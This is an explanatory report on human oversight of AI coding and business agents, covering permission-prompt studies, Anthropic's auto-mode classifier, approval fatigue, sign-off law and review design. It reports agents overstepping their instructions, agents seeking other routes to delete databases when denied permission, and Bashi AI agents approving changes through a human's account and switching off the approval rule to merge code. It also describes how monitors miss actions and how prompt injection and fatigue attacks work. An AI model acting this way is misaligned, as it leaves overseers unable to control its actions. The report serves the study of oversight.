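Anthropic wanted to know how often people catch a dangerous command in a stream of ordinary ones. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

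The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Testers caught just 17% of the dangerous commands before they had much chance to get tired, so more breaks would have helped only a little. The later fall to 5% has drawn attention as a measure of fatigue, but it is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap the prompt. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall reflects who was still answering rather than fatigue.

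It is unclear how well the 13.6% carries over to ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a live database would probably look harder. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, though the low-prevalence effect would produce the same pattern.

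An earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so auto mode does not reach 89% simply by blocking everything.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. It missed 116 commands, and testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. At least for people working under these conditions, requiring both auto mode and human approval for every action would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

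### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts to approve a single action, but 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but people also reject plans and prompts for different reasons. They often reject a plan because they want a simpler approach or a different feature, not because the plan is dangerous. A prompt usually concerns a routine step in work they have already requested. At the invented company, where 1% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject 1% of prompts, so a 3% rejection rate is not necessarily low. Neither figure measures how many errors people caught. Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous command planted in the prompts, but reported no such test for plans.

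Some independent evidence suggests that plans are a good place to involve people. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants oversaw agents on live websites using four strategies that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not equally improve people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment.

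A plan also leaves out the details where many errors occur. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one action. "Find the duplicate accounts, then delete them" is a good plan, but an employee who studied it for ten minutes would still lose 300 live accounts to the faulty filter. The agent may also depart from the plan, as coding agents often did in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed. Approving a plan is a good way to settle what the agent should do, but its actions still need a separate check.

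### How auto mode decides

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode. It replaces most prompts with a classifier, in this case a language model that reads a proposed action and decides whether to block it. Anthropic describes three tiers:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions covered by a user's own narrow rules. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow any program to run.
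- Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the developer can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Only the actions it stops go on to the second stage, where the model reasons before it decides. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but let a few more dangerous actions through.

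The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the results that tools return, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. This makes the check more independent than one that reads the agent's explanations, but it also hides useful evidence. In the deletion case, the classifier would see the employee's request to remove duplicates and the agent's command, but not that the filter had selected 300 live accounts.

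The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, disabling security logs or skipping a required review. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. But this safeguard works only when the classifier recognises such an action, and the earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated attempts.

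When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run. These later prompts are unusual and come with a reason for suspicion, so they ought to hold attention better than a prompt every ten seconds. Anthropic reports no test of how well people answer these later prompts.

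### What auto mode misses

The most realistic test used 52 real actions at Anthropic in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The earlier version of auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's shared history. The classifier could miss the faulty deletion in the same way, because the employee did ask the agent to remove accounts.

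Later tests found lower miss rates. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the study with testers. It missed 12% of the simulated attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. These tests used different kinds of action, so they do not show a steady improvement from 17% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages would also shift if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

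Other companies' coding agents use similar checks. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Code also has a two-stage checker that does not read tool results. The checker in OpenAI's Codex does read shortened results, and can run read-only queries. In principle, a checker like that could run the faulty filter as a search, find the live accounts and stop the deletion. But it also reads anything an attacker has planted in those results.

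In a comparison commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested 72 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no checker, so almost all of the resistance came from the models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's automatic reviewer reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The test therefore provides good evidence about the models but little evidence about which checker is better.

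### What people do once the prompts stop

Before auto mode became the default, many users had already moved away from approving each action. In Anthropic's earlier data, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users did, and also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust, but cautions that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. New users now start in auto mode without first spending weeks learning what the agent tends to get wrong.

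The agent also stops on its own, more often on complex tasks. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a summary of the same research, reports that Claude Code pauses for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses are useful because the agent asks about an ambiguous instruction just when a person can help. But they still rely on the agent to flag its own problems, and an agent that believes its filter is correct has no reason to ask.

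### When asking more often makes things worse

If each prompt wears down the reader a little, there should be a point beyond which additional prompts do more harm than good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. It starts with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan labelled as dangerous. A language model gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to a reviewer. The probability that the reviewer judges the ℓth request correctly is

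r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests, then gets 2 percentage points worse with each one. Reliability is down to 50% by the 50th request and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
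|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer lets about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones through. Sending all of them lets about 47 through, because the reviewer uses up their best attention on harmless requests and reaches the dangerous ones later in the queue. This depends on the software picking out dangerous actions better than chance. If it chose at random, sending more would always catch more on average, since even an exhausted reviewer still catches 20%.

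In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the software asks the reviewer about 88% of harmless actions, the reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it asks about only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches it.

These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real people, and says that the result follows from this assumption. The overall failure rates are also high partly because Turan chose difficult actions. The model provides a reason to doubt that more approvals always mean more safety, and a list of things to measure.

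In Anthropic's study, which provides a rough first measurement, the testers began at about 17% rather than the assumed 100%. Turan's software can only allow an action or ask about it, and no threshold would make that safe with reviewers like these, so the software would also need to be able to block actions.

### Three alternatives

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that companies should stop treating human approval as the gold standard. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine predicts that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first and then an okay job, but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compares them to nurses who stop responding to false alarms. Anthropic's results support the predicted decline, but not the claim that people do a good job at first.

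Amazon's alternative is to limit what each agent can do and keep a person responsible for it. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the software narrows these for each task. Every agent has its own identity, so the log shows which agent acted and for which employee. If an agent causes an outage, the employee who deployed it is responsible, even if they didn't approve the step that caused it.

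Others in the industry have reached similar conclusions. Google Cloud's Francis deSouza describes a move to defences that AI leads and people oversee, and IBM warns that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Naming a responsible employee does not restore 300 deleted accounts, so most of the protection in Amazon's scheme has to come from the limits. The limits can also fail, and Brandwine describes agents that fixate on deleting a database and look for another way when they lack permission. In Brandwine's experience, explaining why the action is forbidden works much better. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should let people rule out a whole approach, not just one command.

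**Automatic checks** have the strongest direct evidence, though most of it comes from a company testing its own product. With the earlier version's error rates, auto mode would stop about 8 of the invented company's 10 harmful actions a day and about 4 of the 990 harmless ones. If the company sent those 12 actions to an employee for approval, two-thirds would be harmful, compared with 1% if the employee had to approve everything. Nearly two harmful actions a day would still run unnoticed.

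In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checks are better than constant clicking but wants more independent confirmation. Willison also describes an attack that a checker might miss because each command looks like an ordinary step. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the program that downloads them steals the user's data.

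Willison prefers **limits set beforehand**. An agent that cannot reach private data cannot leak it, no matter what it reads or how tired its overseer is. But the right limits are hard to set. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

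People may also avoid setting firm limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action, another saw only those a model escalated, and a third first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

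The people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, and those with the model's help blocked 54%. Those who had written rules blocked only 40%, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since calling the airport to confirm a flight does little harm. But every action involving private data was excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any acceptable ones, and only 10 of the 35 people chose it. A company can avoid this problem by having its security staff set the few limits that matter most.

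**Requiring approval only for irreversible actions** is a compromise that keeps people involved where a mistake would be permanent. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the law sometimes requires human involvement. In Anthropic's earlier data, less than 1% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so this approach could require few prompts.

Giving people the most dangerous decisions may still make sense even though testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, because those testers were clicking through a stream of prompts with little context. Someone who reviews ten requests a day, with five minutes for each, is doing a different job. Hossain and colleagues found that people did better with more context, which supports part of this argument, but none of these studies tested the whole arrangement. The argument also fails if the company reduces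 the number of prompts but gives the employee no more time for each one that remains. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and stakes

These alternatives work well together, because they suit different actions. The company can sort its agents' actions by asking whether it could undo each one before much harm is done, and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that its 1,000 daily actions look like this:

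| Action | Number a day | Can the company undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 600 | Nothing to undo | Usually none | Runs, and appears in the log |
| Edit a customer record | 250 | Yes, from saved versions | A few minutes' work | Runs, with random audits |
| Refund up to $60 | 100 | Sometimes | Up to $60 | Runs, within an hourly limit |
| Refund over $60 | 15 | Sometimes | Hundreds of dollars | An employee approves it |
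| Send a message with personal details | 30 | No | A stranger learns a customer's address | Software compares the recipient with the customer's record, and an employee decides on mismatches |
| Delete accounts in bulk | 5 | Only if the company keeps copies | Up to $100,000 | An employee approves it after seeing which accounts would go |

The $60 threshold comes from the earlier calculation that a 30-second check is worthwhile only for losses above $62.50. If two messages a day have mismatched recipients, the employee answers 22 prompts instead of 1,000. Spending five minutes on each would take less than two hours.

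That calculation counted only the employee's time. A prompt also has a cost in attention, which Turan's model can illustrate. Beyond the reviewer's capacity, one extra prompt makes the next decision 2 percentage points less reliable. If the next decision is about a deletion that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the extra prompt adds

0.001 × $100,000 × 0.02 = $2

of expected harm, four times the $0.50 of time that it takes to answer. The curve is an assumption, so the $2 is only illustrative. But it shows how prompts about $20 refunds can be harmful even if the employee has time for them.

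Reversibility depends on the system as well as the action. If the database marks accounts as deleted but keeps their data for 30 days, the faulty filter leads to a morning of restoring accounts instead of a $100,000 loss. That change would protect the company more than any improvement to the approval prompt, and it works even when nobody is paying attention. For actions that the company can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. For actions it can't reverse, the agent has to ask before acting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if the agent has already sent the message when it asks, the person is receiving a notification and has no control.

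Sorting tools by their consequences can also go wrong. Yan tested a language model that did this using only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats. A rule that relied on the model's sorting to block one kind of action would have failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it. The invented company has few enough tools to sort by hand, and can require approval for any new tool until someone has examined it. Sorting is harder for a coding agent that can run any command, because the same tool can list files or erase them. A person or a classifier has to judge each command instead.

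A table like this also treats each action separately. Looking up an address is harmless, and so is sending a message to an approved supplier, but together they can disclose a customer's home address. The check on messages therefore has to cover the recipient, the content and where the agent got that content. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files and data each new file came from. It detected 89.2% of the violations in their tests, and when they let it block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

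## Sign-off by a named person: law, evidence and accountability

At the invented company, an employee approves every bulk deletion of accounts. If the company records the approval under the employee's name and holds the employee responsible for the result, the approval is a sign-off. Organisations require sign-off for three different purposes:

- To catch errors. The signer examines the deletion and refuses it if something is wrong.
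- To assign responsibility. If 300 live accounts disappear, everyone knows who has to answer for it.
- To give the people affected a human decision. A customer whose account the company closes may want a person to have considered the case, even if software would have reached the same result.

A signature can assign responsibility without catching any errors. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. Every change to the main copy of its code needed approval from an account other than the author's. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes, excluding routine updates by a bot, had such an approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead.

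GitHub, which hosts the code, recorded each of these decisions as an ordinary approval by Manji. Manji had personally made some of them and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. An auditor would see a two-person check and know whom to hold responsible, but could not tell whether anyone had looked at the change.

In two later cases a person did look, but signing off still didn't prevent the problem. An engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fix an invalid figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and both changes were merged without the fix.

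### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 14, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rule would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that issues refunds.

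The Act names automation bias and requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. Awareness is a modest goal, since teaching people about automation bias prevented only some of their errors in Skitka's experiment.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation,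 so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used for biometrics and employment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

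### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to reconsider it.

Read literally, "solely" means an organisation could escape the rule by having someone click "approve" on every decision. Regulators have tried to close this loophole. The EU's data protection authorities, in joint guidance, required oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office took the same view of decisions that a human has rubber-stamped.

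In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement. None defined the word precisely, but together they suggested three elements. The person must have the competence and authority to disagree with the software, must understand how it reaches its results, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

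The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act permits more of these decisions than before, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still let people contest a significant automated decision and obtain human intervention.

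Some of the guidance treats agreeing with the software too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. This is a poor test when errors are rare, because even a perfect signer would nearly always agree, and could disagree more often only by refusing good actions.

The right to ask for a human afterwards has a different weakness. Green points out that people have to request one after the decision has already harmed them, and many won't know that they can. This right still serves the third purpose of sign-off better than any other part of the law. An employee who approves an account closure without hearing from the customer may catch an error, but the customer gets little of what they would want from a human decision.

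### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can leave people worse protected. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms for important decisions, but the algorithms make errors, can be biased and cannot respond to individual circumstances.
2. Oversight policies offer a human overseer as the remedy, which makes these algorithms acceptable.
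3. The remedy works only if people can recognise the algorithm's mistakes and improve on its decisions.
4. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
5. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem safe without making them safe.
6. They also shift responsibility from the leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the front-line staff who use it.

Green concludes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval.

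For the fourth premise, Green cites research on automation bias and on police and judges. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, typically to detain people the software had recommended releasing. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the fifth. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it may not change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court needed better evidence that judges could correct its errors.

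The fourth premise is weaker for AI agents than for the systems Green studied. An employee can check whether a refund went to the right account, whereas no one can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. The evidence is mixed even for predictive systems. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green also accepts that better design could improve oversight, though not enough to remove the problem.

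One can also reject the third premise, because a human overseer may be useful for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act and fairness, treats oversight as a way to provide accountability and empathy as well as to reduce bias. A benefits officer who listens to a claimant may provide both without correcting the software. This is a good reason to involve people, but it does not justify using an algorithm that makes too many errors.

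The fifth premise is partly a claim about what governments would do if they couldn't point to a human overseer. Green gives examples of officials using oversight to defend a system, but does not measure how often they would have abandoned the system without that defense.

None of these replies refutes Green's conclusion, which calls for evidence but does not reject oversight. That evidence may be hard to get. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm in minutes that the invented company has named a signer, but would need an experiment to find out whether the signer catches faulty deletions.

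### The moral crumple zone

Green's sixth premise draws on the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

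Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed its users, as did the police chief, who called the investigation sloppy. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the companies were responsible for putting such a system into use.

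It is sometimes fair to blame an overseer. The Uber operator in Tempe could have put the phone away, although Uber had designed a job that made inattention likely and barely supervised it. Manji chose to let agents approve changes through the lead's account, so it is reasonable to hold Manji responsible for the 71 approvals.

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility help separate these cases. An employee who must sign off on 200 deletions a day from the agents' descriptions alone lacks the knowledge to judge them and probably can't stay attentive. The signature mostly protects the managers who set up the work.

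### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

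A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" model, which took gender and nationality into account, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" model that did not use either. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

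Despite the warning, people followed the generic model's advice as readily as others followed the fair model's. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

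These professionals often went against the model's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. The model's bias still affected their choices, so frequent disagreement is weak evidence that human involvement protects anyone.

The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

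The experiment was simpler than real hiring, with a few euros at stake and six facts about each applicant. The professionals also made each choice themselves, whereas a signer usually sees a decision the software has already prepared. This could make a signer more likely to accept that decision, but the experiment did not test it.

### Why a second signature may add little

If one person misses errors, an obvious remedy is to add a second person. Hospitals have done this for decades by having two nurses check certain medicines. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing what the first one found.

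Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. Nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks, but rarely did them independently. Many checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse had told the second something that could influence the result. Westbrook and colleagues found that primed checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing the number or severity of errors.

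According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of one study, errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to. Perhaps these nurses asked for help when they had a real doubt. But the study was observational, so they may have been more careful in general.

Experiments show that a second check can work, but the benefit depends on the type of error. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and colleagues found that two nurses caught more errors than one in a simulated emergency. NursingCenter (2019) reports that double checks were better at catching a wrong vial, but that their advantage in catching errors in weight-based doses was not statistically significant.

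It also helps to tell the checker exactly what to check. ECRI's *Independent double checks* describes a simulation in which the second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity.

The benefit of double-checking in ordinary hospital work is less clear. A review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, which PSNet (2019) summarises, found 13 studies. Only one of the three good studies showed fewer errors with double-checking, and none of the 13 showed less harm to patients.

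*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes per double check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If both figures held in the same hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile for a drug that is fatal at the wrong dose, but not for a vitamin tablet.

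Two people who work separately catch more because they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two employees each catch 60% of harmful deletions when working alone. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if the second employee knows the first has approved a deletion, they may look less closely and catch only 20% of what the first missed. Together they would then miss 32%, not much better than the 40% one employee would miss alone.

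The first employee may also take less care, knowing that somebody else will check. If c is the share that one careful person catches, two people who both relax will do worse than that one person when each catches less than

1 − √(1 − c)

If one reviewer working alone would catch 60% of errors, two reviewers checking independently must each catch more than about 37% to do better together. Double-checking can diffuse responsibility, a risk mentioned in the survey of oncology nurses. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding a second crew member made no detectable difference.

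As with automated checks, separation doesn't help if the same thing misleads both people. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, distinguishes slips that arise in one person's mind from errors that the task causes, such as misreading a badly printed decimal point. A second person will probably catch a slip but is likely to misread the decimal point too. At the invented company, one of the two employees should therefore get the list of affected accounts directly from the database, without seeing the agent's description or the other employee's answer.

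A signature cannot show whether any of this happened. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a review of ways to get nurses to follow double-checking rules, similarly notes that hospital records can show that nurses completed a check but not that they did it independently.

### Company rules for AI-assisted changes

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This is the best-known example of a senior sign-off rule, but the rule may not exist. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) traces the report to an email about recent outages from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the retail site had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped shoppers from checking out for six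 hours. It also cites internal documents in which Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If this is right, a senior engineer's signature would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki was outdated or checked the advice against another source.

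Amazon does confirm a related rule, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which it introduced after an outage in December 2025. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending had gone down in one region. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* relays the newspaper's account of a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. Amazon also changed the controls that had allowed the mistake, which makes the case seem less like a moral crumple zone than if it had only blamed the user.

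Bashi AI adopted its rule because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents, and it was preparing for a security audit. Before the rule took full effect, only 103 of 391 changes had both an independent approval and a passing test for the exact version that went in. Most of the others lacked independent approval.

Bashi's agents could also switch off the approval rule. On 25 September, one agent removed it for administrators, and that agent and its helpers then merged nine changes before restoring it about two hours later. They could do this because they used Manji's login, which had permission to approve changes and to alter the rule. Manji now recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of people, and letting only people change the rule.

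Other organisations have chosen differently. GitHub now lets its AI reviewer approve changes, as Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*. Manji notes that these approvals can count towards the number a project requires. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system, voted against banning AI-generated code. Contributors are accountable for reviewing and testing whatever they submit, as Smith (2026) explains in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*. The policy makes clear who is responsible, but relies on that person to do the checking.

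### What a signer needs

The signer needs independent information. Both of Bashi's engineers told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. One found a test that failed in three of five runs even though the automated checks had passed. They thought reviews added little when they only read the changes or confirmed what the automated checks had already shown. The engineer who found the failing test also used AI agents to draft reviews, and Manji warns that a person who verifies an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

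A signer also needs **time**. One Bashi engineer approved eight linked changes in ten minutes, each with a written review. Together, the changes altered 1,325 lines of code. The engineer may have studied them beforehand, but the record doesn't show whether they did. If the invented company thinks a bulk deletion takes five minutes to check, it has to set aside five minutes for each one.

**Competence** does not always come with seniority. A senior engineer who has never worked on the billing system may be less able to judge a change to it than the junior engineer who maintains it. The AI Act's preamble mentions training and authority, and a company could add a simpler test by asking whether the signer could explain what would happen if the action were wrong.

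**Authority to refuse** means that a refusal stops the action. Bashi's engineer had that power but wrote the objection into an approval, where it had no effect on the software. Manji advises putting conditions in a formal request for changes, which can block the merge.

Finally, a signer must be able to refuse **without a penalty**. When harmful actions are rare, even a good signer may be wrong in most refusals, while approving nearly always looks right. A manager who criticised every mistaken refusal would soon teach the signer to approve. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study were already reluctant to challenge their employers' guidelines, and penalties would presumably make them more so. An hour's delay is minor compared with a deletion that could cost $100,000, and managers should tell signers this before they have to refuse one.

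## Review screens that make people check for themselves

A signer who reads an agent's explanation first is likely to interpret the evidence in light of it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A review screen can show the evidence first. At the invented company, the employee would look at the accounts an agent wants to delete, decide which ones should be deleted, and only then read the agent's reasons.

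Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required pause interrupts a quick judgement.

### Five designs

The most direct design has the employee **record a judgement first**. The screen shows two customer accounts, and the employee answers whether they belong to the same person. The agent's answer then appears, and the employee can change theirs. A disagreement gives the employee a specific reason to look again, and the company can analyse the saved first answers later. This works only if the employee has enough evidence to judge without the agent. Otherwise the first answer is a guess, and the employee will sensibly abandon it for the agent's.

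A lighter version puts the agent's answer behind a button and lets the employee **choose whether and when to see it**. Someone who has asked for advice may read it with a question in mind, but a busy employee can still click the button immediately.

The review screen can also require the employee to **state what the approval rests on**. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An employee might answer, "that two accounts with the same surname and postcode belong to one customer." The employee can check that assumption, and it is often false.

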